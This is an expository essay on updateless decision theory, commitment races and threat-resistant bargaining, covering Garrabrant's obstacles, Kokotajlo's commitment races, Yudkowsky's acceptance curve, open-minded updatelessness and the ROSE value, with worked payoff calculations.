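Demski's method makes an agent updateless about calculations it does after choosing a policy, but not about those it has already done. Nobody has found a satisfactory way to remove this limit. Scott Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) illustrates the problem with a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent knows the bit and can take either $5 or $10. A predictor doesn't know the bit, but is otherwise much more powerful than the agent and can tell what the agent would do for either value of the bit. If the bit is 1, the agent receives a large reward if the predictor expects it to take $5 when the bit is 0.

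Suppose the reward is $100. The best policy is to take $5 when the bit is 0 and $10 when it is 1. This pays $5 half the time and $110 the other half, for an average of $57.50. But the agent ends up with $10 every time. When the bit is 0, it knows that it can't get the reward, so it takes $10. When the bit is 1, it also takes $10, because it no longer controls what it would have done with a 0.

Garrabrant thinks this is less contrived than it looks. Someone who wants to be able to keep secrets may have to act evasively even when they have nothing to hide, because otherwise any evasiveness would reveal that they had a secret. Poker players face the same problem when they try to hide their hands.

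An ordinary updateless agent can solve the problem by using its prior, the beliefs it held before it learned the bit, to choose a response to each value. But a logical inductor's beliefs do not divide neatly into a prior and later evidence. Its probabilities come from the calculations it has already made, and nobody knows how to remove the effect of one calculation while keeping the useful results of the others.

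One attempted solution was the universal inductor, roughly a logical inductor that has not been shown any mathematical facts, but Garrabrant reports that it does not work for this purpose. *Doubts about Updatelessness*, a later essay, considers how such an inductor handles the digit-of-pi problem. The essay describes growing doubt that an agent can be fully updateless about logic, rather than only partly updateless, as Demski's method allows.

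Garrabrant's *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017) explains why observations are easier to deal with than the results of calculation. In the usual models, the agent knows all the consequences of its beliefs from the start and learns only from observations. It can therefore choose a response to every possible observation in advance, and its later selves can follow these instructions without thinking. An agent that learns by calculating becomes more capable over time. Its early self cannot list everything it might work out or decide how to respond to each result. It has to choose a program that will decide later, which means handing control to a more powerful agent that it does not fully understand. Garrabrant compares this to a person trying to direct a powerful AI.

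In the $10 game, B's early self could easily write down a response to each of A's possible demands. It would be harder to write an instruction such as "take $1 if A would have demanded $9 anyway, but refuse it if A is counting on you to give way". To follow this, B's later self has to study A's reasoning, and may learn that A will demand $9. The early self has to trust the later self not to treat that demand as fixed and settle for $1.

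Demski and colleagues argue in recent work on self-modification that it is generally implausible for a desirable property to persist by itself when an agent changes its own code. Showing that it will persist requires knowing enough about the agent's whole design, and everything else the argument relies on must persist too. A disposition to ignore certain calculations would have to meet the same standard.

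A later comment on Demski's post argues that the timing problem has no general solution. Even an agent with many stages, each deciding how the next may use what it learns, would have to make some decisions with too little or too much information. To know in advance which information to ignore, it must already have thought about that information or have been lucky in its initial beliefs. The comment recommends looking for a balance that works in our world instead of one that works everywhere.

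Two bargainers also have to consider each other's timing. Suppose A chooses its policy after a second of thought and B after a minute. B has time to work out A's policy before choosing its own, so if A demands $9, B may regard that as settled and take $1. B could avoid this by choosing after half a second, but then A would have a reason to choose even sooner. With less time to think, each knows less about whether the other will give way.

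## Why would an agent commit before it knows the other side?

If A works out B's demand before fixing its own, A may settle for $1, so it may prefer not to work out B's demand first. In his 2019 essay *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo calls this a commitment race, in which each agent has reason to commit before it learns what the other has committed to.

### Bullies and cowards

Kokotajlo's argument is about agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and do not care how their options came about. Such an agent treats a low offer the same way whether it results from bad luck or from someone else's threat. Kokotajlo calls these agents both bullies and cowards, because they will threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating and will usually give in to a threat they believe.

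An agent may commit before it knows the other side because the first to commit can largely control what the other does. Concern for reputation can protect the other agent by giving it a reason not to give in. For example, even a purely calculating child will not hand over lunch money if that invites more bullying. But this protection fails when the stakes are high enough or reputation matters too little.

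"First" here means earlier in logical order, not in time. As in the number-writing game, A can do worse by learning B's demand if B expects A to adapt to it.

A can be caught in this way without seeing B's demand. A rough guess at B's reasoning, or a few minutes thinking about the game's incentives, may convince A that B will hold out. A therefore has some reason to commit before thinking much at all. If B can follow A's thoughts, A also cannot bluff, which adds to the pressure to commit quickly.

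### Three possible opponents

Whether A should commit before it knows its opponent depends on whom it expects to meet. Suppose there are three possible opponents, with probabilities r, s and t that add up to 1. The first has already committed to demanding $9, the second insists on $5, and the third gives way to a commitment but otherwise splits the money evenly. The table shows what A gets from each.

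| Opponent | Probability | A commits to $9 unseen | A waits and responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed on $9 | r | $0 | $1 |
| Insists on $5 | s | $0 | $5 |
| Gives way | t | $9 | $5 |

A expects 9t dollars from committing and r + 5s + 5t dollars from waiting. If r, s and t are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, A expects $6.30 from committing and $4.60 from waiting, so it commits. If they are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, it expects $2.70 from committing and still $4.60 from waiting, so it waits. A could also commit to $5 before it knows the other side. With either set of probabilities, it would then expect $4.50, ten cents less than from waiting, because it would get nothing instead of $1 from an opponent fixed on $9.

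Since the probabilities add up to 1, waiting is worth 5 − 4r dollars, and A should commit to $9 when t is above (5 − 4r)/9. With r at 0.1, A needs at least a 51% chance that its opponent gives way. With r at 0.3, it needs only 42%. So if A decides that some opponents it took to be fair-minded are really fixed on $9, committing becomes more attractive relative to waiting because waiting is worth less, even though committing is no more likely to succeed.

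Suppose A and B both hold the first set of beliefs. Each expects $6.30 from committing, so both commit to $9 and get nothing. If most other agents do give way, A and B were unlucky to meet each other. But if most agents share these beliefs and reason the same way, the beliefs are false, because most agents will commit to $9.

The calculation so far also favors waiting, because it assumes that the third kind of opponent will split the money evenly with A. One of Kokotajlo's bullies would instead notice that A was waiting and commit to $9 itself. A would then get $1 from it instead of $5, and waiting would be worth only 1 + 4s dollars. If r, s and t are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, committing is worth $3.60, while waiting is worth $4.60 if the third opponent shares evenly but $3 if it is a bully. In the second case, A may commit even though it thinks the commitment will probably fail.

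### Many commitments at once

An agent that becomes updateless binds itself much more broadly than Schelling's house buyer, who committed to one price for one house. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a whole collection of commitments at once.

Suppose A becomes updateless at noon. From then on, its noon beliefs determine how it will respond to each of B's eleven possible demands, from $0 to $10, and what it will do in every other bargain it enters. They also determine which later discoveries can change its response. If A thought at noon that 70% of opponents would give way, it may have chosen to demand $9 whatever it later learned about how stubborn opponents are. It could instead have planned to lower its demand if it learned that few opponents give way, but it would have avoided that plan if it thought opponents would exploit it.

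An agent that commits this early may regret it. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from that point on, and was later glad that he had no way to bind himself. He also describes a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Things could have gone very badly if she had been able to make any threat credible.

Kokotajlo compares the race to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing or ending the game by taking the larger part of a growing pot. Both do better if they pass for a while, but each would like to stop just before the other does. A and B would also both benefit from learning more before they commit, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the other. They therefore tend to commit early, when they are least able to choose a good policy.

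### Two standards of fairness

Agents can collide in this way even if neither wants to exploit the other. Kokotajlo gives the example of two AI systems that go to war over what counts as bullying. One might consider it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are well-known rules for fair division, and they often give different splits.

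Suppose A values money linearly, so its second $5 is worth as much to it as its first. B values a sum of money at its square root, so each extra dollar is worth less to B than the one before. They may now demand fractions of a dollar, and still get nothing if they fail to agree.

The Nash solution is the division that maximises the product of the two agents' gains, each measured in that agent's own utility relative to the disagreement point. If A gets a dollars, the product is

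a × √(10 − a).

The product of the two agents' utilities is largest when a is 20/3, so A gets $6.67 and B gets $3.33. Moving ten cents from A to B from this split would lower A's utility by about 1.5% and raise B's by about the same percentage. If A had more than $6.67, the same transfer would raise B's utility by a larger percentage than it lowered A's.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could possibly have gained. The most either could get is the whole $10, which is worth 10 to A and √10 to B, so the condition is

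a/10 = √(10 − a)/√10.

The solution is a = 6.18. A gets $6.18 and B gets $3.82, and each has about 62% of its highest possible utility.

If A insists on the Nash solution and B insists on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, A demands $6.67 and B demands $3.82. Their demands total $10.49, which is 49 cents too much, so they lose the whole $10. If each had adopted the other's rule, they would have demanded $6.18 and $3.33, and the deal would have gone through with 49 cents left over. They clash because each has settled on the rule that favours it, which could easily happen if agents find the arguments for a rule more convincing when it pays them more.

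Both rules would give $5 to each agent if A and B valued money in the same way, and neither depends on the units used to measure utility. They differ in how they treat outcomes that nobody chooses. Suppose a law caps A's share at $8. The Nash solution still gives A $6.67, because the cap rules out only divisions that the solution would not have selected anyway. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution reduces A's share to $5.42, because the most A could get has fallen. Neither rule is obviously wrong, since people could reasonably disagree about whether lost opportunities should count.

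### What learning costs

It may seem that A could do better than by committing blindly or waiting if it studied its opponent and demanded as much as that opponent would concede: $1 from an opponent fixed on $9, $5 from one that insists on $5, and $9 from one that gives way. If these opponents have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, A would get $7.40 on average, compared with $6.30 from committing blindly.

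But an opponent that would have given way can now commit to demanding $9, knowing that A will discover this and ask for $1. If every such opponent does this, A's average payoff falls to $1.80. Once about a fifth of them do, A would have done better by committing before it knew its opponent.

Critics of updatelessness see a general trade-off. If A lets its action depend on a piece of information, it can respond well to that information, but B may be able to use it to manipulate A. If A ignores the information, B can't manipulate it this way, but A may hold out against an opponent that was never going to concede. The right choice depends on how other agents will respond. A has to estimate this from its prior, the beliefs it holds before it learns more, so no rule about what to ignore suits every agent.

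A also cannot avoid B's influence by learning everything and then deciding which parts to use. B can influence that decision if it depends on what A has learned, and if it does not, A has in effect decided in advance.

Defenders of updatelessness object that this makes the agent sound afraid of information. They say the agent can learn that B demands $9 and still refuse, if refusing was the best policy. They think knowledge could harm such an agent only if someone deliberately punished it for knowing, even though doing so left them worse off.

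The critics agree that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes. Their concern is that A's earlier self, before knowing what kind of opponent B was, had to decide whether B's demand would change A's action. An agent will choose to hold out for $9 if it starts with the first set of beliefs about opponents, but not if it starts with the second. Two agents of the first kind can learn everything about each other and still make incompatible demands, because each has already decided not to let this knowledge lower its demand.

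This reply seems right. The agents don't have to stay ignorant, but they can still race to commit to a rule for using what they learn. If both start out believing it is safe to learn more about each other, both will keep thinking and may still reach a deal. Whether they start with this belief is partly a matter of luck.

### Would capable agents avoid the race?

Kokotajlo argues that intelligence may not be enough for an agent to see the danger and choose better commitments, because the pressure to commit early applies before the agent is as wise as it will later be. The agent may be highly capable in general but not yet have thought enough about bargaining.

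Another objection is that people rarely make devastating threats, and AI systems might behave similarly. Kokotajlo points out that a person can't adopt a lifelong commitment on a whim, whereas a program can adopt one by changing its code, and may more easily convince others that the commitment is real. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against, or have less reason to care about their reputation. People also do make brutal threats and fight destructive wars, especially where no authority can stop them.

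Perhaps any AI foolish enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would also fall for many other arguments of the same form, and so would be too incompetent to do harm. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but does not want to rely on it. He is not certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, but thinks the stakes are high enough to justify more work on preventing them.

Greater intelligence may not help agents reach agreement as much as one would expect. A sufficiently capable AI will beat a human at Go, but becoming more capable does not make it easier for the AI to beat a copy of itself, because the copy improves too. Bargaining is in some ways like playing against the copy. More capable agents can find better ways to reach agreement, but also better ways to get a little more of the surplus, and nobody has shown that the first ability must grow faster.

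Competition might eliminate reckless agents, since an agent that always holds out for $9 of the $10 surplus gets nothing whenever it meets another like it. An agent that waits always gets at least $1, but it may repeatedly lose most of the surplus to agents that commit, so it is unclear which kind would do better in the long run.

There is little direct evidence about existing AI systems. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) deals with agents whose interests partly conflict and who influence each other without communication or any other causal contact. According to a comment on related work, some recent language models tend to reason explicitly about such cases, which seems to help them avoid defecting against identical copies of themselves. But other models may be able to exploit a model that merely expects them to reason as it does, and the comment mentions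 some evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5 was vulnerable in this way. Cooperation with a copy is the easy case, so this is weak evidence of what two different models would do if each could gain by committing first.

*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) proposes testing whether current models make the mistake of endorsing commitments that could rule out later arrangements leaving no side worse off. The Center thinks powerful AI systems might be able to bind themselves in new ways, for example by deploying subagents that have to follow instructions others can audit.

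### Revising a policy after a discovery

An agent that chooses its policy early may overlook some possibilities, which is different from considering them and finding them unlikely. For example, A might fix on $6.67 without having thought of the Kalai–Smorodinsky standard. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) ask what an updateless agent should do if such a possibility occurs to it later.

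A closed-minded agent that discovers a new possibility ignores it and keeps to its plan. This can be disastrous if the plan left out something important, and it is sometimes impossible, as when the agent discovers a rule that forbids its planned move. An open-minded agent asks what probability it should have given the new possibility at the start. It then switches to the policy that would have looked best at the start given that probability, as long as that policy is consistent with what it has already done.

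This differs from ordinary updating. Macé and colleagues illustrate the difference with a game of Chicken between an agent, Alice, and a predictor that moves first but can foresee what she will do. Alice gets 0 if the predictor swerves and she keeps going, −1 if she swerves and the predictor keeps going, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that Alice will keep going whatever happens. At first, Alice has thought only of normal predictors, so she adopts a policy of never swerving.

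The predictor then keeps going, and it occurs to Alice for the first time that some predictors might be "crazy", meaning they never swerve whatever they foresee. Suppose she decides she should have given this a probability of p from the start. Never swerving is then worth −10p on average, and a policy of swerving when the predictor keeps going is worth −1. She should swerve if p is above one in ten.

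Alice swerves if she settles on p = 0.2, but keeps going and crashes if she settles on p = 0.05. Either way, she can be almost sure by now that this predictor is crazy, because a normal one would have foreseen her original policy and swerved. An agent that updated in the ordinary way would therefore swerve in both cases. At p = 0.05, Alice keeps going because she still chooses as if she might have met either kind of predictor.

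A predictor can exploit Alice's open-mindedness. If p is 0.2, a normal predictor knows that if it keeps going, Alice will start to worry about crazy predictors and swerve. So it keeps going, and she gets −1 instead of the 0 she would have got by being closed-minded. Macé and colleagues also consider an agent that refuses to revise its policy whenever a revision would let others exploit it this way. Such an agent would never swerve in this game, so it would get −2 on average when a fifth of predictors are crazy. They prefer the agent that sometimes lets itself be exploited, since it loses only 1.

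The same discovery would matter less in the $10 game, where a failed deal costs A only the $1 it could have had by giving way. If a share p of opponents are fixed on $9 and the rest give way when they predict that A won't, holding out for $9 is worth 9(1 − p) dollars on average and giving way is worth $1. A should therefore hold out if p is below 8/9. Open-mindedness is most likely to prevent a clash when the clash is much worse than conceding.

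The agent still has to decide what probability a new possibility should have had. One proposal is to keep the relative odds of the old possibilities. Suppose A had considered only opponents that insist on $5 and opponents that give way, at odds of two to seven, and then thinks of opponents fixed on $9. If A gives these a probability of 0.1, the others get 0.2 and 0.7, and A commits to $9. But discovering that some opponents are fixed on $9 may give A reason to doubt that so many of the others give way, in which case the old odds should change too. Macé and colleagues leave the choice of method open.

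Another reason for open-mindedness is that a fully updateless agent may never learn from experience. Suppose the predictor's coin lands heads and it asks for $1,000, then repeats the request every week without tossing the coin again. An agent that chose to pay the first time has no new reason to stop, so it pays $52,000 a year for an outcome that did not happen. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a reference entry that Abram Demski last edited in 2026, describes the aim of open-mindedness as letting some probabilities change without fully updating on the evidence.

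Being open-minded about standards of fairness can help A and B reach a deal, but doesn't guarantee one. Once A considers the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, it can lower its demand from $6.67 to $6.18. This is worthwhile if A thinks the chance that B insists on that solution is more than about 7.3%. B can likewise lower its demand from $3.82 to $3.33, which is worthwhile if it thinks the chance that A insists on the Nash solution is more than about 6.6%. If both estimate the chance at 10%, both concede and make a deal, leaving 49 cents unclaimed. If both estimate it at 5%, they keep their original demands and get nothing.

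Macé and colleagues suggest that an open-minded agent might close its mind to save computation, or because it fears acquiring beliefs or preferences that it now rejects. It might also do so because other agents can simulate a fixed policy more easily, which makes the policy a more effective commitment. If B can see that A will never reconsider $6.67, B has more reason to accept $3.33. A and B therefore both have an incentive to stop listening before they hear of any other standard.

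## Can a policy of refusal remove the reward for committing first?

A has a reason to commit early to demanding $9 only if the demand earns it more than asking for $5 would. B can influence this by choosing how often to accept it. Yudkowsky has proposed that B use an acceptance curve, a rule that gives the probability of accepting each possible offer.

### The acceptance curve

Suppose B thinks $5 each is fair, and A demands x dollars, with x above 5. B accepts with a probability just under 5/x. A's average payoff is then just under

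x × 5/x = 5 dollars,

however much it demands. B gets 10 − x dollars when it accepts, so it expects just under 50/x − 5. If A demands $6, B accepts about 83% of the time and expects $3.33. If A demands $9, B accepts about 56% of the time and expects $0.56.

If the probability were exactly 5/x, A would have no reason to prefer a fair demand to a greedy one. Yudkowsky therefore sets it slightly below 5/x, and a little further below as the demand rises. Rounding down to a whole percentage has this effect.

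| A demands | B accepts | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | 83% | $4.98 | $3.32 |
| $7 | 71% | $4.97 | $2.13 |
| $8 | 62% | $4.96 | $1.24 |
| $9 | 55% | $4.95 | $0.55 |

B could also deter A by refusing every offer below $5, but if A honestly believed that B's fair share was $4.99, they would lose the whole $10 over a cent. Under the curve, most deals still go through when the disagreement is small. B's aim is to make the demand unprofitable rather than to retaliate, so it refuses only as often as it must.

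B's answer depends on how much A demands, not on when or how A became committed. A expects $4.95 from demanding $9 whether it commits before B has thought about the game, rewrites its own code or refuses to listen. If both agents choose their demands at the same time and B can predict A's, B can ask for what A leaves with the same probability that it would have accepted A's demand, and ask for $5 otherwise. Yudkowsky concludes that commitment races happen only between agents that behave foolishly when an opponent appears committed.

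A can use the same rule when it makes the offer. Suppose A thinks $5 is fair but knows that B refuses anything below $9. A can offer $9 with probability 55% and a smaller sum otherwise. B then expects $4.95, so it gains nothing by insisting on $9.

The curve isn't meant for cases where nobody chose to make the offer small. A farmer shouldn't refuse a poor harvest, because refusing won't make the field yield more. Similarly, if the rules of an experiment prevent A from offering more than $2, B should take the $2. People in laboratory games are much more likely to accept $2 when they know about such a limit.

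A program that always demands $9 is a harder case. If its maker chose the figure without considering how anyone would respond, B loses 45 cents on average by using the curve instead of taking the $1. But if B always accepts the demands of simple programs, A has a reason to turn itself into one. Yudkowsky suggests using the curve whenever someone appears to have designed the program.

### Making the curve work

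The margin that deters A is very thin. By demanding $9 instead of $5, A loses only five cents on average against the curve in the table. If A cannot tell B from agents that accept anything, and a share f of its possible opponents are of that kind, demanding $9 brings it

9(0.55(1 − f) + f) = 4.95 + 4.05f dollars.

This is more than $5 when f is above about 1.2%, so one such agent in 80 is enough to make the large demand worthwhile. The others could compensate by refusing more often. If a fifth of responders accept everything, the rest would have to accept the $1 offer less than about 44% of the time to deter A. If more than five in nine accept everything, the rest cannot deter A even by always refusing.

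People seem to refuse low offers more often than Yudkowsky's curve requires. In one set of laboratory results, they accepted $5 out of $10 96% of the time, $4 79% of the time and $1 20% of the time. A proposer facing these people would expect $4.80 from an even split, $4.74 from keeping $6 and $1.80 from keeping $9. Refusing this often may make sense among strangers when it is known that some of them are easy to exploit.

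A also has to believe that B will follow the curve after seeing the offer. When B's random draw comes up "refuse" on a $4 offer, B would gain $4 by ignoring the draw. A logical decision agent has the same reason to refuse as it has to pay the driver in the hitchhiker's problem, but A needs some way to know this.

The essay *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an attempt to use such a curve at work. Its author, who ran a risk analysis team, told his manager that the probability of his staying would be 100% if he got the top performance rating, 90% for an average rating, 70% for a below-average one and 50% if he was put on an improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die and stayed. The manager didn't see the roll. The author had offered to use a random number generator that could be checked afterwards, but the manager thought this was unnecessary. One commenter warned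 that the tactic would permanently damage trust in most other workplaces.

### Giving way in Chicken

The same method works in Chicken, where the fear of a crash makes it more important to give way often. Suppose a driver gets 5 for going straight while the other swerves, −1 for swerving while the other goes straight, 0 if both swerve and −100 if they crash. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would be worth (5 − 1)/2 = 2 to each driver. B considers this fair, but A commits to going straight.

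If B swerves with probability p, A expects

5p − 100(1 − p) = 105p − 100.

A's expected payoff is less than 2 when p is below 102/105, or about 97.1%. B can therefore swerve 97% of the time and still leave A with an expected payoff of 1.85, slightly less than A would have got from the coin toss. B expects −3.97, which is much better than the −100 it would get by never swerving.

Suppose a demand is worth x to the agent making it, a fair deal is worth f, and no deal is worth d. The other agent can give way with any probability below (f − d)/(x − d) without rewarding the demand. This limit is higher when getting no deal is worse for the agent making the demand.

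B has to know these payoffs. If a crash cost A only 20, the limit would be 88%, and swerving 97% of the time would give A an average of 4.25, more than twice the value of the coin toss. If B knew nothing about A's payoffs, it would have to never swerve to be sure of not rewarding the threat, and it would then crash into every driver who was really committed.

### Threats and offers

Yudkowsky's wider advice is not to reward threats. The advice doesn't cover every conditional demand, because offers are conditional too. The driver in the desert says, in effect, "Pay me $1,000 and I'll take you to the city." An arsonist might say, "Pay me $1,000 or I'll burn down your house." People who are known to pay will receive more proposals of both kinds. They benefit from more offers of rides but not from more arson threats, so they should pay the driver and refuse the arsonist.

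Parfit distinguished threats from warnings, in which the speaker announces an act that would be worse for the listener but not for the speaker. Ignoring a warning does not remove the speaker's reason to act.

To tell an offer from a threat, we need a baseline, which is what the speaker would have done with no hope of influencing the listener. The driver would have driven on, and the arsonist would have left the house alone. The baseline is less obvious when A and B divide $10. A's offer of $1 makes B better off if the baseline is no deal, but if the baseline is an even split, A is threatening to destroy B's $5 unless B gives up $4 of it.

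In July 2026, participants in an online discussion considered whether refusing an unfair offer is itself a threat. In the opening post, a proposer plans to keep $9 because more money is better, not to hurt anyone. The responder says that neither of them will get anything unless it gets at least $5. Carrying this out would hurt both, and the responder says it only because it expects the proposer to give in. If nobody should give in to threats, it seems that the proposer should ignore the responder's demand.

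Some participants answered that if every possible refusal counts as a threat, the players can only surrender or make threats, and the word no longer distinguishes a destructive demand from ordinary negotiation. Another participant thought that a threat must involve a consequence that the wider culture considers illegitimate. In this sense, telling a burglar that you will call the police isn't a threat, and neither is refusing an uneven split, but refusing anything below $9 is. A third view was that both refusals are threats, that making a threat is sometimes the best strategy, and that the right response to a threat is to give in only some of the time.

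Parfit's definition supports the third view, since B would be hurting itself as well as A by refusing. But whichever definition we use, B needs a reason to build its curve around $5, and the payoffs alone cannot provide one. One participant imagined Alice and Bob dividing apples. Bob says that each apple is worth two units to him and only one to Alice, but he may have chosen a different scale. He might also claim more because he is hungrier, and Alice might reply that he should get less because he is heavier. They have to decide which of these facts matter before they can calculate a fair share.

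The formula works equally well for a greedy standard. If B thinks it deserves $9, it can accept with a probability just under 1/x when A keeps x dollars. A's best response is then to keep $1 and offer B $9. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* asks why B would not choose a rule that favours it, such as accepting with a probability equal to the square of its share. That rule is a poor choice because A's best response is to offer about $6.67, which B accepts only four times in nine. B then expects $2.96, less than the $5 it would get from an even split. The curve built around $9 avoids this problem and fails only if A answers with a curve of its own.

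### When the standards differ

Suppose B thinks it deserves $6 and A thinks it deserves $5. Each uses an acceptance curve based on its own standard. If B demands $6, A accepts with probability 5/6. If A offers $5, it keeps $5 for itself, though B thinks A should get only $4, so B accepts with probability 4/5. Ignoring the small margins that make the curves work, they expect:

| | Chance of a deal | A expects | B expects |
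|---|---|---|---|
| **B demands $6** | 83% | $3.33 | $5 |
| **A offers $5** | 80% | $4 | $4 |

They lose an average of $1.67 in the first case and $2 in the second. If each had refused any offer below its own standard, they would have lost all $10. The curve would also help the two agents from the previous section who disagree about whether to use the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. They would reach a deal about 93% of the time, whichever of them made the offer.

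B gains nothing from its higher standard, because it would have received $5 in both cases if it had agreed that $5 was fair. But A is worse off, although it asked for no more than half. When B demands $6, A could get $4 by always accepting, but it gives up 67 cents on average to avoid rewarding the demand.

Some waste of this kind may be unavoidable. Stuart Armstrong proved that no bargaining solution can both leave nothing unclaimed and give the other side no incentive to lie about what it values. In response, Yudkowsky looked for a way to remove that incentive while wasting as little as possible.

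An earlier version of the idea does not use chance. Each agent begins with the split it considers fair, then makes a series of offers that are worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side. For example, A might start at $5 each and give up ten cents of its own share for every cent it takes from B's. B does the same from its preferred split of $4 for A and $6 for itself. Their offers meet when A gets about $3.89 and B gets about $4.89, and they throw away the remaining $1.22. Each receives less than the other thought it deserved, so neither has profited from its own standard of fairness.

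### The same argument in reverse

In his 2023 essay *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, Anthony DiGiovanni, who works on preventing conflict between AI systems, gives the name Fair Policy to the plan of making a fair demand and refusing unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness. He argues that it solves bargaining only if almost every capable agent adopts it, or if the other agent chooses its own policy as a best response to yours.

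The second assumption is doubtful because A, which uses the Fair Policy, does not itself best-respond. It gave up 67 cents to avoid rewarding B's demand. B may likewise consider A's insistence on $5 unreasonable and refuse to reward it, and B may have committed to $6 because it expected most agents to give way.

In a discussion with Yudkowsky, another critic made the reversal more explicit by arguing that an agent can look at the other's standard of fairness and punish it for having the wrong one. Suppose B uses the curve built around $5, and A wants B to accept that A deserves $7. A's policy is to demand $7 from any agent that considers this fair and $9 from any agent that thinks A deserves only $5. B expects $0.55 if it keeps its standard and $3 if it accepts $7 as fair, so a best-responding B would change its standard.

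This punishment costs A only $0.05. Against B's original curve, demanding $9 instead of a fair split lowers A's payoff from $5 to $4.95 and B's by $4.45. The curve's gentle slope saves most of the surplus in an honest disagreement, but it also lets A put pressure on B at little cost. B could make the punishment more expensive for A by always refusing $1, but then B would get nothing.

Yudkowsky expected superintelligent agents to choose policies that give an opponent no reason to try to be more sophisticated. He denied that they would each pick a level of sophistication, with the $9 going to whoever picked the higher one. If an opponent tried to be more sophisticated anyway, he would refuse any offer below $9. The critic replied that the refuser also loses, since it could have had the $1. A rule against rewarding such attempts is also a standard of fairness, at a higher level, and an agent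 may not share it if it starts out believing that most others will simulate it and give in.

### Would agents converge on one standard?

Yudkowsky compared commitment races to the Prisoner's Dilemma. He had developed timeless decision theory because he doubted that two highly rational agents who knew each other well would have to defect. He recommended being equally suspicious of the claim that one bargainer must get $9 because it moved first in logical time, especially if this means the agent with less computing power wins.

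DiGiovanni thinks the comparison leaves out the difference between a collective action problem and a bargaining problem. In the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and need only a reliable way to reach it together. When A and B divide $10, both want a deal but they want different ones, and being better at making reliable agreements does not determine which agreement to make.

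Even the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a bargaining problem if the players can use a shared random draw. With the payoffs from Dai's game, one player could insist on a draw in which it defects while its opponent cooperates 79% of the time, and both cooperate the rest of the time. It would get 5.79 on average and its opponent would get 1.05, slightly more than the 1 the opponent gets when both defect.

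How well a way of bargaining works depends on whom the agent meets, so agents may not converge on the same standard. An AI system that has mostly dealt with agents that give way may learn to bargain differently from one that has mostly dealt with stubborn agents, and each may be right about its own past opponents. Even two agents that follow the same decision theory may describe the problem differently, notice different evidence or calculate with different shortcuts. A's decision to be fair then gives it little reason to expect that B will be fair too.

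DiGiovanni raises a further problem for the series of descending offers. He imagines an AI, Clippy, that expects another AI, Friendly, to back down if they have no procedure for avoiding conflict. If Clippy agrees to the procedure, Friendly has less to fear from a disagreement and may ask for more, so Clippy refuses to take part. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had refused, which is harder to verify than a promise about what Friendly will actually do.

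DiGiovanni does not expect most agents to make extreme demands. Fair demands are compatible with a wider range of opponents, and evolution tends to favour a taste for symmetrical outcomes. He expects intelligent agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but he objects to the claim that the Fair Policy makes this almost certain.

### From one game to a decision theory

Wei Dai objects for a different reason, because he does not know how to turn Yudkowsky's approach to one game into a general decision theory, even an informal one. The curve requires a fair split as an input, and in a more complicated situation it may be unclear what the alternatives are or what counts as a demand. Dai had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and believed others were stuck at about the same point.

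Dai also thinks the answer may be quite different from Yudkowsky's. Perhaps every agent tries to make the best commitments as quickly as it can, using whatever tricks it has to limit the danger, or perhaps agents use some disorderly mixture of racing and trade. If so, theorists cannot assume they already know roughly what a rational bargainer should do and only need to get an AI system to do it.

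Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural problem he did not know how to solve. He said he had described properties that a solution should have, which were enough to rule out some naive proposals. He did not claim to have derived a solution from first principles. His curve is therefore a plausible rule for this game, but no one has shown that logical decision theory requires an agent to follow it.

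Kokotajlo's position lies between Yudkowsky's and Dai's. He agrees that agents worthy of being called rational will probably handle commitment races well. But he is less confident about the AI systems people will actually build, because their designers may use a conventional theory that recommends best responses, or the systems may pick up bad habits early.

He also doubts that a simple decision theory will handle such situations better than a wise person would. One of his suggestions is to give an ordinary utility-maximising agent a strict rule against being exploited. The agent would reject any action that let another agent profit from bullying it. It could revise the rule as it learned more about ethics and bargaining, provided that it also checked the revisions for exploitation.

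DiGiovanni replied that such a rule prevents exploitation but not necessarily conflict, because an opponent may have adopted its own rule against compromising, expecting to gain from it. Kokotajlo agreed, and gave the example of a rock, which cannot be exploited because nobody gains by threatening it, but which someone may still smash. He thought that bullying would become unprofitable if enough agents had defences against exploitation, and he found some encouragement in history. Most people would probably pay a ransom for a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is uncommon in most countries because governments suppress it.

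Dai was less encouraged by the human record. People give in to many bad threats, and AI systems that learn from people or defer to them might do the same, or might face threats unlike any that people have dealt with. Kokotajlo expected AI systems to do better than people by default, but considered the risk serious enough to make commitment races one of his main priorities.

### The ROSE value

The ROSE value ("random-order surplus extraction"), proposed in 2022, is a general bargaining solution designed to resist threats. It assumes that both sides know all the available actions and what each action is worth to both of them. In its basic form, it also assumes that they can pay each other.

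For two agents, the calculation starts by letting one of them move first. This agent chooses its move assuming that the other will reply with whichever move gives the other the highest payoff, and it gives the other just enough of its own payoff to choose the reply with the largest total payoff instead. The second agent can then propose the best combination of moves overall, guarantee the first agent what it was going to get and keep the rest. The calculation is repeated with the roles reversed, and each agent's ROSE value is the average of its two results.

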